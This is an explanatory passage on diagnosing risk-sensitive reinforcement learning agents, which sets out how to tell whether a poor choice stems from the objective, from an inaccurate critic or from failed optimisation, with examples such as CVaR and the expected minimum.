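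If the exact objective favours B, the designer can then calculate the same objective from the critic's learned distributions. If that result favours A, the critic is wrong, and replacing its distributions with the true ones should correct the choice. In larger environments, where the true distributions are unknown, the designer can compare the critic's predictions with the returns from many fresh episodes. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates of the lower quantiles may explain why their mean-CVaR objective lowered performance in some tasks with fixed datasets.

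Ávila Pires and colleagues show another way to expose an inaccurate critic. One of their agents had to finish quickly while keeping a second reward above a limit, with a weight of 50 on violations. The agent was too cautious, and it became even more cautious when they raised the weight to 500, although this change should hardly affect the best policy. This suggests that the larger weight magnified small errors in the predicted returns.

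If B scores higher than A under both the objective and the critic but the policy still picks A, the optimisation has failed. With only two actions, the designer can force the agent to take B for a while and see whether it keeps choosing B afterwards. An agent that stays with whichever action it started with is probably stuck in a local optimum, as QR-SRM can be. In a larger problem, the designer can look for similar failures by scoring every trained policy on every objective. In the moon-landing task, the agent trained on CVaR at level 0.2 scored lower on that measure than another agent did. If more training runs confirmed that gap, the choice of objective couldn't explain it, because the other policy is better by that same objective.

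Noisy gradients can also make the optimisation fail. Cherrat and colleagues list a cost factor for each spectral measure equal to the average squared weight on the quantiles. This factor is 10 for CVaR at level 0.1 and about 2.3 for the expected minimum of four draws. Both objectives rank B above A, so a designer whose CVaR agent keeps failing on that pair can try the expected minimum before changing anything else.
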